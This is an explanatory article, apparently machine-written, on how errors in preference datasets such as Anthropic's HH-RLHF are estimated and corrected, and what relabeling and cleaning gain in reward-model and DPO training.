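# Relabeling and cleaning existing preference data: what the measured gains are

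## What is a preference corpus, and how is one cleaned?

A preference corpus is a published collection of comparisons used to tune language models. Each comparison, called a preference pair, contains a prompt and two responses, one labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected" by a person or another language model. Developers usually use comparisons to make chatbots helpful and safe, partly because relative judgments are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations, as *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) notes. Collecting comparisons still costs money, and researchers often reuse a few public corpora, including their mistakes. Cleaning a corpus means removing suspect pairs, swapping their labels or giving them less weight before training. In relabeling, a person or a model judges the existing pairs again, and the new labels replace the old ones.

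In one pair from HH-RLHF, a corpus that the AI company Anthropic built from conversations with its own models, a user who has been asking for date ideas calls board games a great one and asks whether the assistant would recommend any others. In the chosen response, the assistant claims to be an expert on board games and offers to invent a custom one. The rejected response lists dancing, a trip to the beach, a long walk and cooking together. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) reread part of the corpus for *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment* and count this label as a plain mistake. Even if "others" meant other board games, the chosen response names none.

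### What training does with a pair

Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen response and y_r for the rejected one. A reward model is a model that gives any response a score r(x,y). The Bradley-Terry model turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first response:

P(y_c preferred to y_r) = σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimizing the reward-model loss, averaged over all pairs:

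L_RM = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r))

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a second stage then adjusts the policy, the language model whose responses the training is meant to improve, so that it earns high scores without drifting far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) does away with the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from a known result: the policy π that best trades reward against drift from a reference model π_ref is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β), where β sets the price of drifting. Solving for the reward gives β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. That term is the same for both responses, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. The policy therefore carries an implicit reward, r̂(x,y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), and the DPO loss has the same form as before:

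L_DPO = −log σ(r̂(x,y_c) − r̂(x,y_r))

Now let Δ be the score of the truly better response minus the score of the worse one. The effect of a wrong label fits in a line:

correct label: ∂L/∂Δ = −σ(−Δ); wrong label: ∂L/∂Δ = +σ(Δ)

A wrong label reverses the sign of the update, so training pushes the worse response up and the better one down. It also changes the size of the update, because both losses put more weight on pairs that the model ranks against their label. That weighting is sensible when the label is right. But if the model already scores the better response three points higher, a correct label gets a weight of about 0.05, while a wrong one gets a weight of about 0.95 in the opposite direction, about twenty times as much.

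Training still works despite wrong labels because they are usually in the minority. The noise-corrected version of DPO in *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) relies on the same condition, that the chance of a flip is below one half. In the simplest case, where a share ε of labels is flipped at random among many similar pairs, the pulls from correct and flipped labels balance where σ(Δ) = 1 − ε. At ε = 20%, the lead Δ stops growing at about 1.4 points. The model still ranks the two responses in the right order, but with less confidence. Training has no such protection against mistakes that follow a pattern, such as a habit of preferring the longer answer, because a model can learn the pattern.

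Randomly flipped labels still do measurable harm. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO on partly flipped labels with DPO on clean labels, using a reward model to judge the responses to 2,000 prompts. A score of 50 means the results are as good as with clean labels. The score is 45.9 with 10% of labels flipped and 34.5 with 30% flipped.

### The four corpora

Most research on cleaning uses the same few corpora. The table gives their sizes as used in *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025), which benchmarks 13 cleaning methods. Other studies use other versions and splits, so their totals differ.

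| Corpus | Source of the responses | Source of the labels | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Anthropic's language models | Crowd workers | 169,352 |
| UltraFeedback | 17 language models | GPT-4 | 60,917 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Language models | People and AI together | 81,105 |
| HelpSteer2 | Language models and human writers | Crowd workers | 9,125 |

HH-RLHF is the oldest of these and the one researchers have scrutinized most. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowd workers chat with a model and choose between two responses at every turn. In the helpfulness half, the workers chose the response they considered more helpful and honest, using their own understanding of those terms. In the other half, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response, which the released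 corpus marks as rejected. Yeh and Li instead describe these workers as choosing the less harmful response. Bai and colleagues left out ties and the weakest preferences, and weighted the remaining pairs equally. They spot-checked the workers' writing but did not filter workers by label quality.

All of UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, which scored each response from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. A later version converted the scores to preference pairs. PKU-SafeRLHF consists of harmful prompts that language models wrote in 19 categories, with labels for both harm and preference. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated each response on five qualities. Yeh and Li used a later edition in which crowd workers also compared the two responses to each prompt on a seven-point scale.

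### Why the labels are doubtful

Anthropic's researchers labeled about 320 test examples themselves and agreed with the crowd workers on about 63% of them, compared with 50% expected by chance. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, but suspect the sample was unlucky because their reward model also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. Agreement was higher among OpenAI's labelers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports 72.6% agreement among the labelers who produced the training data and 77.3% in a second group, hired without the screening test that the first had passed.

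Using more careful labelers does not eliminate disagreement. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time (±4 points). *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that taking the majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. So some of the disagreement comes from slips that voting averages out, but much of it remains after the vote.

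These figures don't determine the noise rate ε, the share of pairs whose label is wrong, because different noise rates can produce the same agreement. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, 63% agreement with the crowd workers would put ε at 37%. If both groups erred equally often and independently, ε would be about 25%. If nobody erred, but three quarters of the pairs were toss-ups that each group settled at random, agreement would still be about 63%.

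The board-games pair is an example of a wrong label. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of an even choice from HH-RLHF. A user wants help with an outdoor running routine, and one response asks what kind of running the user is interested in while the other asks what kind of program. Neither label would be an error. A worse sort of even choice arises when both responses are bad, as when a user asks for advice on robbing a neighbour and neither response objects. Yeh, Wang and colleagues point out that annotators had no way to record "both are bad" and had to pick one. In other pairs, the better response depends on taste. When a user asks for more things to do in San Diego, one response suggests Legoland and the zoo and the other suggests shopping and craft beer, and each is clearly better for some users.

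Some methods assign each pair a probability that its label is flipped. The method in *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) treats a pair as ambiguous and drops it from training when this probability is 0.5, and trains towards the opposite label when it is higher. A single probability works well enough for labeling mistakes and near-ties, but it doesn't distinguish a pair that leaves everyone indifferent from one that splits people into two firm camps. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a taxonomy of annotator disagreement, separates random variation from systematic variation, which a model could learn to represent.

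Differences of taste are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) obtained the individual judgments behind two corpora. Leaving out cases where every annotator rated the responses as tied or nearly tied, they found that annotators preferred opposite responses in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref, which has four annotators per pair, and in 24% of those in HelpSteer2. In a sample they read by hand, length played a part in about four out of ten disagreements and an underspecified prompt in about two. The original release of HelpSteer2 had left out the pairs with high disagreement, so anyone who cleans it starts with many of the contested cases already removed.

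Yeh, Wang and colleagues took the HH-RLHF pairs on which their own annotators disagreed and sorted them by the cause of the disagreement. They attributed 37% to different thresholds (such as how bad a mediocre answer is), 29% to different criteria, 28% to subjective questions and 2% to mislabeling. The 2% covers only these disputed pairs, so it doesn't measure the noise rate of the whole dataset. A clear mistake is a pair on which new annotators agree with each other and against the old label, so most clear mistakes would fall outside this group.

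### Finding suspects and treating them

Cleaning involves two decisions, how to find suspect pairs and what to do with them, which Yeh and Li's benchmark treats separately. The simplest detector is a model judge, a language model prompted to score both responses. Yeh and Li had GPT-4o score each response from 1 to 10 and flagged a pair when the rejected response scored higher. Another approach trains reward models on the corpus itself and flags the pairs with the smallest gap r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) between the chosen and rejected responses. The researcher has to choose beforehand what share to flag, such as the bottom 10% or 40%. A committee of reward models flags a pair when most or all of them score the rejected response higher. A few methods ignore the label and drop pairs for other reasons, such as a prompt that is too simple.

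These detectors flag labels that differ from a model's prediction, which is only indirect evidence of a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favour one response about as decisively when annotators are split as when they agree, so a label that a model confidently contradicts may reflect a minority preference. Yeh and Li themselves warn that automated cleaning could remove minority viewpoints.

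The choice of treatment matters for the same reason. Flipping a pair, which means swapping its chosen and rejected responses, corrects a wrong label. But flipping the two questions about running only replaces one arbitrary label with another, and flipping the San Diego pair overrides the preference of anyone who likes shopping. Removing a pair can't introduce a new wrong label, but it discards any useful information in the pair. Lowering a pair's weight keeps it in the data but limits its influence on training.

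### Measures and comparisons

Studies of cleaning report four main measures. Held-out accuracy is the share of pairs kept out of training on which a reward model scores the chosen response higher. It is judged against the corpus's original labels unless the held-out pairs were cleaned too. A reward-model benchmark score is the same share on a fixed outside collection, such as RewardBench, whose makers removed incorrectly labelled pairs by hand. The win-tie rate is the share of prompts on which a judge finds a policy's response better than, or equal to, a rival's. Ties count in full, so two equally good policies both score above 50% whenever there are ties. Average gold reward is the mean score a policy's responses get from a gold reward model, which the study treats as the standard. Its units are arbitrary, so the same policy, trained on uncleaned HH-RLHF, averages 6.0 under one of Yeh and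 Li's gold reward models, 0.66 under another and −5.0 under a third.

The measured gain also depends on what the cleaned corpus is compared with. Yeh and Li train one policy on the cleaned corpus and one on the original, so a developer can see which corpus to use, but not why it works better. Removing pairs also makes the corpus smaller, and a shorter training run can change the policy regardless of which pairs were removed. A study can separate the effect of cleaning from the effect of size by also training on a random subset of the original that is as large as the cleaned corpus. Yeh and Li's tables do not include this run.

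Cleaning is hardest to justify when compared with spending the same money on adding new pairs to the corpus, either with new responses or from another source. Yeh and Li put the cost of judging the roughly 160,000 training pairs of HH-RLHF with GPT-4o at about $350, or a fifth of a cent per pair. Judging a new pair of similar length with GPT-4o would cost about as much, plus the cost of generating the two responses.

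## How many labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data are wrong, and what did correcting them gain?

Two studies from 2024 found that reward models contradict roughly a quarter of the labels in HH-RLHF. Both teams corrected the data, retrained on it and reported better models. However, not all of those labels are necessarily wrong, because a reward model can also contradict a label when the model is wrong or when neither response is really better.

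### Ten reward models trained on the same pairs

HH-RLHF shows which response won but not by how much. In January 2024, Wang and colleagues proposed using reward models to estimate the strength of each preference. They pooled the helpfulness and harmlessness data and split it again. The *Dataset Card for hh-rlhf-strength-cleaned*, which accompanies their data, lists about 151,000 training pairs and 17,000 validation pairs. The team then trained ten reward models on the training pairs, varying only the order of the data.

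For each pair, model m produces a score gap d_m. Wang and colleagues computed the mean μ and the spread s of the ten gaps:

d_m = r_m(x,y_c) − r_m(x,y_r)

μ = (1/10) Σ d_m

s = √((1/10) Σ (d_m − μ)²)

A large positive mean indicates that the models score the chosen response well above the rejected one, and a mean near zero indicates that they can barely separate the two. A negative mean indicates that they score the rejected response higher, even on training pairs, where the loss pushed them to score the chosen one higher. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of −2 gives the recorded choice a 12% probability.

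The spread indicates how much the result depends on the order of training. With a spread of 1.5, training order could easily explain a mean gap of −0.5, but not one of −3. Averaging removes only the effects of training order. All ten models learned from the same data with the same loss, so if the data favor a misleading shortcut, all ten are likely to learn it.

About 25% of the pairs had a negative mean gap, which would be roughly 38,000 of the training pairs. As an outside check, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. They sorted these pairs by mean gap, split them into groups of 500, and counted how often GPT-4 agreed with the original label in each group.

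| Group of 500 validation pairs | GPT-4 agrees with the original label |
|---|---|
| Lowest mean gaps | 16.4% |
| Mean gaps near zero | 54.4% |
| Highest mean gaps | 95.6% |

The sampling error on a group of 500 is at most about plus or minus four points, so the middle figure is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected by chance, while the other two are far from it. In the lowest group, GPT-4 agreed with the reward models rather than the crowd workers on five pairs out of six. But each group is only about 3% of the validation set. Most pairs with a negative gap are closer to zero than the lowest 500, and GPT-4 agrees with the reward models less often on those pairs.

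Wang and colleagues print one pair from each part of the range of gaps. In the pair with the high positive gap, a user asks whether a woman is to blame for being raped. The chosen response holds the rapist fully responsible, and the rejected one calls it partly the woman's fault. Few people would dispute that label. In the pair with a gap near zero, the one about the running routine, both responses ask nearly the same question.

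The pair with the strongly negative gap is harder to classify. A user asks for funny pranks that cause mild pain. One response lists some, and the other asks who is supposed to get hurt. A worker judging helpfulness would pick the list, but a worker judging harm might well pick the question. HH-RLHF contains both kinds of label, and Wang and colleagues trained each reward model on the helpfulness and harmlessness halves together. A sensible label from one half can therefore produce a negative gap if it conflicts with what the models learned from the other.

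### What the suspect pairs teach a new model

If a negative gap marks a bad label, training on such pairs should make a reward model worse. Wang and colleagues tested this by sorting the training pairs by mean gap and splitting them into ten slices of about 15,000 pairs each. They trained a new reward model on each slice and tested all ten on the validation set. Because the slices were the same size, the amount of data could not explain differences between the models.

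The 20% of pairs with the lowest gaps hurt validation performance. Models trained on the next 20% reached about 50% accuracy, so these pairs taught them almost nothing. The remaining 60% produced useful reward models, although the slice with the highest gaps did not produce the best one. Pairs with an obvious answer may teach a model little about less obvious ones.

Wang and colleagues concluded that the corpus contains incorrect, ambiguous and normal pairs in roughly these proportions, but the slices could have behaved the same way even if every label were correct. Suppose the longer response is better in 75 of every 100 pairs, and the ten reward models have learned to score responses only by length, with longer ones higher. They will give a negative gap to the other 25 pairs, which are all correctly labeled. A new model trained only on those 25 will learn to favour the shorter response,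 so it will rank three quarters of the validation pairs the wrong way round.

The GPT-4 labels are the main evidence against this explanation. If the lowest pairs were correctly labeled exceptions to a crude rule, GPT-4 should have agreed with most of their labels, but it agreed with 16.4%. This evidence is weaker if GPT-4 shares the reward models' bias toward length or any other surface feature, because it would then make the same mistakes on the same pairs.

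Wang and colleagues then flipped the labels of the lowest 20% of pairs. A reward model trained on the flipped pairs learned preferences that carried over to the validation set. This result adds little independent confirmation because it follows almost automatically from the first. The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so flipping every label in a slice and reversing the sign of every score leaves the loss unchanged. If a slice produces a model that ranks 40% of the validation pairs correctly, the flipped slice should therefore produce one that ranks about 60% correctly, apart from chance variation in training.

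If a share w of a group's labels is wrong, flipping them all leaves a share 1 − w wrong, so flipping helps only when more than half are wrong. With GPT-4's labels as the standard, flipping the 500 validation pairs with the lowest gaps would cut the share of wrong labels from 83.6% to 16.4%, but flipping pairs with gaps near zero would raise it from 45.6% to 54.4%. Most of the improvement from flipping every pair with a negative gap therefore comes from the pairs with the most negative gaps, and very little comes from those near zero.

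Wang and colleagues also tried gentler corrections. One of them subtracts the mean gap μ from the score difference inside the loss:

L_margin = −log σ(r(x,y_c) − r(x,y_r) − μ)

The margin loss offsets the ordinary loss's heavy weighting of pairs that a model ranks against their label. When the current gap is −3, the ordinary loss gives a pair a weight of 0.95, while the margin loss gives it 0.5 if μ is also −3. When the gap and μ are both +3, the margin loss gives a weight of 0.5 and the ordinary loss gives 0.05. The correction moves weight from pairs whose labels conflict with the ten models' scores to pairs whose labels agree with them, without classifying any label as wrong.

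### Three sets of labels for the same test

The same crowd workers labeled the training and validation sets, so the validation labels presumably contain the same faults. Wang and colleagues therefore scored their reward models in three ways: against the original validation labels, against GPT-4's labels, and on only those pairs where the two sets of labels agree.

The model trained on uncorrected data looked best when evaluated against the original labels, but not on the other two sets. Wang and colleagues plot the accuracies as curves and do not tabulate them, so the study is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

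A model can score higher on faulty labels by reproducing their errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 validation pairs, 20 are labeled wrongly. A model trained on the uncorrected labels matches 70 of the 80 correct labels and, having learned some of the workers' habits, 12 of the 20 wrong ones. It scores 82% on the original labels but picks the better response in only 78 pairs. A model trained on corrected labels matches 72 of the correct labels and 4 of the wrong ones, so it scores 76% but picks the better response in 88 pairs.

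This reversal can't come from random slips alone. If a share ε of the validation labels is flipped at random, a model that picks the better response with probability q will have an expected score of

measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε)q

As long as ε is below one half, this rises with q. Random noise lowers the scores of good models but keeps the models in the right order, so a corrected model that was truly more accurate should still have scored higher on the original labels. Unless the uncorrected model led by chance, either correction made the model worse or some of the labels it changed follow a pattern that recurs in the validation set. That pattern could be a bad habit of the crowd workers, or a reasonable preference, held by a minority of them, that the ten reward models had learned to override.

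The other two test sets don't show which it was. One uses GPT-4's labels, which favour whichever model's preferences are closest to GPT-4's. The other includes only pairs on which GPT-4 and the workers agree. Its labels are more trustworthy, and it can show whether correction made a model worse at judging clear cases, but it leaves out the contested pairs, which correction was meant to fix.

### From reward model to policy

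Wang and colleagues also used the corrected reward models to train policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. Training was more stable than with the uncorrected reward model. The resulting policies answered harmful prompts clearly better but improved less on helpful prompts.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the preference data for harmful prompts may be noisier, leaving more labels to correct, and that the goals of helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. The prank example fits the second explanation. If ten reward models trained on both halves tend to score the more cautious response higher when the goals conflict, flipping the labels they contradict will make the corpus more cautious. The policy would then improve on harmful prompts without changing much elsewhere, whether or not the flipped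 labels had been mistakes.

GPT-4 judged the responses in this comparison and also supplied the labels that supported the score gap. If GPT-4 has preferences that people don't share, both the detection of bad labels and the improvement in the policy would look better than they are.

### A committee of outside models

*How Reliable Is Human Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models?*, the first version of a study by Yeh, Wang and colleagues (October 2024), used eight public reward models rather than training its own on HH-RLHF. Each model scored both responses in a pair. For more than 25% of the pairs, few or none of the eight gave the higher score to the response labeled as preferred.

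Votes from eight separately trained models should be stronger evidence than ten training runs on the same data. If each model erred on a quarter of the pairs, all eight would oppose a correct label about once in 65,000 pairs with independent errors, and once in four with identical errors. The real rate is between these figures and probably well above the first, because the models have much in common. Seven of the eight are built on Llama or Mistral, and at least four of them trained on UltraFeedback, so they learned partly from GPT-4's scores.

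At least four of the models had also trained on HH-RLHF itself, which biases the count in the opposite direction. Their training had already pushed them towards the labels they were voting on, so they probably supported some wrong ones.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues selected the eight models by their RewardBench scores, which range from 76.9 to 89.0. All eight score at least 96.9 on RewardBench's ordinary chat pairs, but on its hard chat pairs the best model scores 76.8 and the worst 50.7, which is no better than guessing. The committee's votes against a label are therefore good evidence of an error when one response is plainly worse, but much weaker evidence when the two responses differ only slightly.

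### Rereading 160 pairs

In *Position* (2025), the revised version of their study, Yeh, Wang and colleagues also had three members of their laboratory who knew the corpus well relabel 160 random pairs, 80 from each half of HH-RLHF. They could answer that the chosen response was better, the rejected one was better, both were good or both were bad. The majority answer became the label, and a pair with three different answers counted as uncertain.

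The majority contradicted the original label on 25% of the pairs and called both responses bad on another 25%. Fewer than 5% were uncertain. On the remaining 45% to 50%, the majority either confirmed the label or considered both responses good. So when the majority picked a winner, it contradicted the original label at least a third of the time. Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with the crowd workers at a similar rate, about 37%.

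The 25% estimate comes from a sample of only 160, so the share for the whole corpus could plausibly be anywhere from about 18% to 32%. The annotators also often disagreed with each other. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another three people would have overturned a somewhat different set of labels.

Yeh and colleagues then read the annotators' notes on pairs where the rejected response had won, pairs where both responses were bad, and pairs with low agreement. They identified six sources of unreliability.

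- **Mistakes by the original labeler.** The board-games pair is one. Yeh and colleagues also counted a pair as a mistake when the annotators had left no note, on the grounds that such errors are usually obvious. A missing note is weak evidence, since an annotator may also have been tired or in a hurry.
- **Subjective questions.** A user who is ill asks for ways to pass the time. The chosen response suggests funny videos or a chatbot, and the rejected one suggests meditation and music apps.
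- **Different criteria.** A user wants a program that reads books aloud and mentions that most of the books are in the epub format. The chosen response asks about the budget and the preferred format, and the rejected one names two products. Yeh and colleagues treat this as a choice between precision and speed.
- **Different thresholds.** Asked when Black Friday sales start, one response says that it depends on the business and the other that they generally don't start until November. Some annotators considered both answers good enough, and others considered both bad.
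- **Harmful suggestions in both responses.** A user wants to poison a pet bird, and neither response objects. The chosen one even remarks that it would be easier to just buy poison.
- **False or irrelevant content in both responses.** A user asks what is wrong with Netflix. One response claims that it tends to stop streaming a series while people are still watching it, and the other that there is a wait of several months for new titles.

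This sorting takes a lot of judgment. In the epub example, the user has just stated the format, and the assistant asks for it again in the chosen response, so one could as easily call the label a mistake.

The sources of disagreement also differ in what they imply about the original label. In the Black Friday example, the annotators disagree about whether the answers are good, but they may well agree on which is better. The original workers had to pick a winner, so this disagreement would never have come up. Because different thresholds are the largest cause of low agreement in this sample, a good part of the disagreement may come from giving annotators more options to choose from, and that part casts no doubt on the original ranking.

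Correcting the label doesn't make a pair useful when both responses are bad. Even with a correct label, the bird pair still rewards one bad answer for being slightly less bad than the other. Yeh and colleagues attribute 39% of the pairs with two bad responses to harmful suggestions, 36% to false or irrelevant content and 25% to different criteria.

In HH-RLHF, workers compare only the last turn of a conversation, and Yeh and colleagues point out that poor answers from earlier turns remain in the prompt. In the Netflix conversation, the assistant first recommended Netflix and then, one turn later, called it a good place to start if you want the worst service. The user's question is a reaction to that. Relabeling the final pair doesn't correct these earlier answers.

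### HH-Clean

Yeh, Wang and colleagues used these findings to design an automatic procedure called source-aware cleaning. It adjusts the corpus according to the committee's votes, for example by removing pairs with low agreement. In the first version of their paper, they report that models trained on the cleaned data, HH-Clean, substantially outperformed models trained on the original HH-RLHF. The 2025 version keeps the six sources and the call for better data, but only briefly describes the committee and the retraining, as earlier work that shows how people and models can clean data together.

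Of the six sources, committee votes suit plain mistakes best, because competent models should nearly all vote against a clearly wrong label. On a matter of taste, the models may split, but they may also all vote against the label because they learned from similar data, which makes the pair look like a mistake.

A vote count can miss pairs in which both responses are bad. Suppose one response gives detailed help with a burglary and the other gives slightly less help. If all eight models and the original label prefer the second, the pair has perfect agreement and stays in the corpus. Catching it requires checking how low both scores are as well as the difference between them. Reward models are less reliable for judging how low scores are, because Bradley-Terry training fixes only the differences in score between responses to the same prompt.

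The procedure behind HH-Clean changes labels, drops hard or contested pairs, and makes the corpus smaller. Any of these changes could improve a policy, so correcting mistakes may explain only part of the gain, or none of it. A year later, Yeh and Li compared committee votes and score gaps with other detectors, testing removal of pairs separately from flipping their labels.

### What the noise estimates measure

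The ten reward models, the committee and the three annotators each disagreed with about 25% of the recorded labels. These similar figures don't establish that 25% of the labels are wrong, because each measures only how often the labels differ from another judge's choices. A reward model that contradicts 25% of the labels on pairs kept out of training has 75% held-out accuracy, which most people who train reward models would take as a measure of the model rather than the labels.

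Suppose that every pair has a right answer, that a share ε of the labels is wrong, and that the judge picks the right answer with probability q, independently of whether the label is right. The judge contradicts a label in two cases: when it is right and the label is wrong, and when it is wrong and the label is right. The share of contradicted labels is then

D = εq + (1 − ε)(1 − q)

and solving for the noise rate gives

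ε = (D − (1 − q)) / (2q − 1)

With D fixed at 25%, the answer depends heavily on how good the judge is.

| Accuracy of the judge (q) | Implied noise rate (ε) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 25% |
| 90% | 19% |
| 85% | 14% |
| 80% | 8% |
| 75% | 0% |

As with the agreement figures for human labelers, the same observation is consistent with very different noise rates. Measuring q on HH-RLHF itself would require knowing the right answers. RewardBench gives a rough estimate of q for the committee, but the same eight models score anywhere between 51% and 99% on its easy and hard chat pairs.

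The 25% isn't an upper limit either. The formula assumes that the judge's errors are independent of the workers' errors, which won't be true of a reward model trained on the workers' labels. If the workers regularly preferred a confident false answer to a hesitant true one, the model will have learned to do the same, and it will give those wrong labels a large positive gap. The ten-model method can't detect mistakes that follow a strong enough pattern, and training can't average them out.

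Other counts of the noise in HH-RLHF are hard to compare because they define noise differently. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) sorts the pairs into six types, accepts two as correctly labeled and keeps only those in a cleaned subset for testing reward models. One of the discarded types is toxic content, which had survived earlier cleaning in both the training and test sets. Discarding toxic pairs is reasonable in a benchmark, but they may still have the correct label, so the number of discarded pairs is a poor measure of how often the crowd workers erred.

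*Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback Through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (Fujisawa et al., 2025) introduces Hölder-DPO, a version of DPO designed to resist wrong labels. It uses the trained policy to estimate how likely each pair is to be clean, and from that the share of mislabeled pairs, without needing a verified set of correct labels. The method detected mislabeled pairs accurately in controlled datasets, where the researchers could check the result. It also found substantial noise in HH-RLHF, and removing the suspect pairs improved several training methods. The controlled test is stronger evidence than a count of disagreements alone, but it doesn't guarantee that the method can tell a mistake from a minority opinion in HH-RLHF, where nobody knows which labels are mistakes.

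A score gap can be useful to a developer even if it doesn't estimate label error. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (2024) uses the difference in scores to adjust reward-model training to the quality of each pair, and reports steadier training and better policies on several preference corpora. This requires only that pairs with low gaps be worse training material on average. Yeh and Li describe a negative gap only as a sign of a possible mislabel.

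The rereading by three people is still the most direct evidence of error, because they could say that both responses were bad and could explain their choices. It suggests that a careful reader would reverse about a quarter of the labels, with a wide margin of error, and discard about as many pairs for having no good response. Some of the reversed labels would be clear mistakes, but another careful reader would defend others. The reward models also flagged about a quarter of the corpus, but they may have flagged different pairs, and a correction helps only if the original label was wrong.

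## What happens when a model relabels a whole corpus?

Relabeling a whole corpus skips the search for suspect pairs. The model's verdicts correct some old mistakes and add some new ones.

If the model is right with probability q, the new labels have an error rate of 1 − q, whatever the old noise rate ε was. Relabeling therefore helps only if the model is right more often than the old labels were. The formula linking disagreement to the noise rate gives the possible outcomes for a model that changes one label in three.

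| Accuracy of the model (q) | Old error rate (ε) | New error rate | Changes that correct a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 10% | 79% |
| 80% | 22% | 20% | 53% |
| 75% | 17% | 25% | 38% |
| 70% | 8% | 30% | 18% |

The break-even accuracy is about 79%. Since q is unknown for disputed pairs, researchers have to compare a policy trained on the old labels with one trained on the new labels.

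### A very small annotator for HH-RLHF

Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, relabeled most of HH-RLHF with two small language models, OPT-125M and Qwen2.5-0.5B. They left out long texts, which reduced the corpus to about 70,800 training pairs, and trained each model on a random 30% of these with the original human labels. They made each model into an annotator, in effect a small reward model, by replacing its last layer with one that outputs a single score and training the whole network with the reward-model loss L_RM. The annotator then scored both responses in each of the remaining 49,500 or so pairs, and the higher-scoring response became the chosen one.

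The gap between the two scores also serves as a measure of confidence. Afzali and colleagues rank pairs by the size of the gap, and when they need a weight between 0 and 1 they convert it:

C = 2σ(s(x,y_c) − s(x,y_r)) − 1

Here s is the annotator's score, and y_c is the response it chose. Equal scores give a confidence of 0, a gap of one point gives 0.46, and a gap of three points gives 0.91. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a confidence of 0.91 means a 95% probability that the crowd workers would make the same choice. The probability that the choice is right may be different.

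Both annotators matched the human labels on only 63% to 64% of the pairs, so relabeling reversed about 18,000 labels. Afzali and colleagues then used DPO to train a larger model from each annotator's family, OPT-1.3B and Qwen2.5-7B, on that annotator's labels. They measured gold reward accuracy, the share of prompts on which a gold reward model (the public Skywork-Reward-V2) scores the trained policy's response above the starting model's. A policy that DPO hasn't improved would score about 50%. No people judged the responses.

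| Training labels | OPT pair | Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels, all pairs | 64.4% | 61.8% |
| Annotator's labels, all pairs | 65.9% | 63.2% |
| Annotator's labels, most confident 50% | 67.5% | 68.4% |
| Annotator's labels, most confident 30% | 67.7% | 71.3% |

Relabeling every preference pair gained 1.5 points for the OPT models and 1.4 for the Qwen models. Keeping only the most confident 30% of the relabeled pairs added another 1.8 points for OPT and 8.1 for Qwen. Selection accounts for a little over half of the total gain for OPT and about 85% for Qwen.

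Selection also helped more than relabeling when Afzali and colleagues trained on the two halves of HH-RLHF separately. Relabeling alone changed gold reward accuracy by between −2.1 and +1.8 points, with the loss coming from the Qwen pair on helpfulness data. Selection added between 3.3 and 6.4 points.

It isn't clear whether selection needed the new labels. A confident annotator usually agrees with the crowd workers, so most of the selected pairs probably kept their old labels. Afzali and colleagues' comparison doesn't include the same 30% with human labels, or a random 30% as a control for size.

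### How solid is the gain from relabeling?

A gain of 1.5 points is small for this test. When Afzali and colleagues scored their larger DPO policies for HH-RLHF on three separate parts of the test set, the standard deviation across the parts ranged from 1.4 to 4.4 points. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The human-label baseline is a bigger problem because Afzali and colleagues report higher figures elsewhere in the same paper. After what appears to be the same training on human labels, OPT-1.3B scores 71.5% and Qwen2.5-7B scores 71.1%, which are 7 and 9 points higher than in the table. Against the higher baseline, full relabeling would make both policies worse by more than five points. Using the most confident 30% would leave the OPT pair 3.8 points below the baseline and the Qwen pair roughly equal to it.

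The scores also compare each policy with a different starting model. Before DPO, each larger model learns to imitate the chosen responses, and the labels determine which responses those are. A policy trained on relabeled data could therefore win more often simply because its starting model is weaker. Afzali and colleagues avoid this problem in one comparison between two finished Qwen2.5-7B policies. The policy trained on the annotator's labels got the higher reward on more than half of the prompts in each of the four datasets. But its training also weighted each pair by the confidence C, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of relabeling either.

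For comparison, Afzali and colleagues include an older method by Tao and Li, in which a small policy labels each pair by picking the response that scores higher under its own probabilities. These annotators matched the human labels on HH-RLHF only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Oddly, Qwen2.5-14B still reached a gold reward accuracy of 81.4% when trained on the new labels, compared with 78.8% on the human labels. With GPT-4 as a second judge, the win rates were 80.7% for the new labels and 75.9% for the human labels.

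Truly random labels would not push a policy in any consistent direction, so the near-chance labels must follow some pattern that both judges reward. That pattern has little to do with which response the crowd workers preferred in a given pair. A policy can evidently score well on this test without learning the workers' preferences, so a higher score is weak evidence that relabeling corrected the workers' mistakes.

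A model trained on the workers' labels could still plausibly improve on them. Random slips mostly cancel out in training, so the model gives a new pair the label the workers would usually give it. But sensible exceptions disappear too, and consistent mistakes remain.

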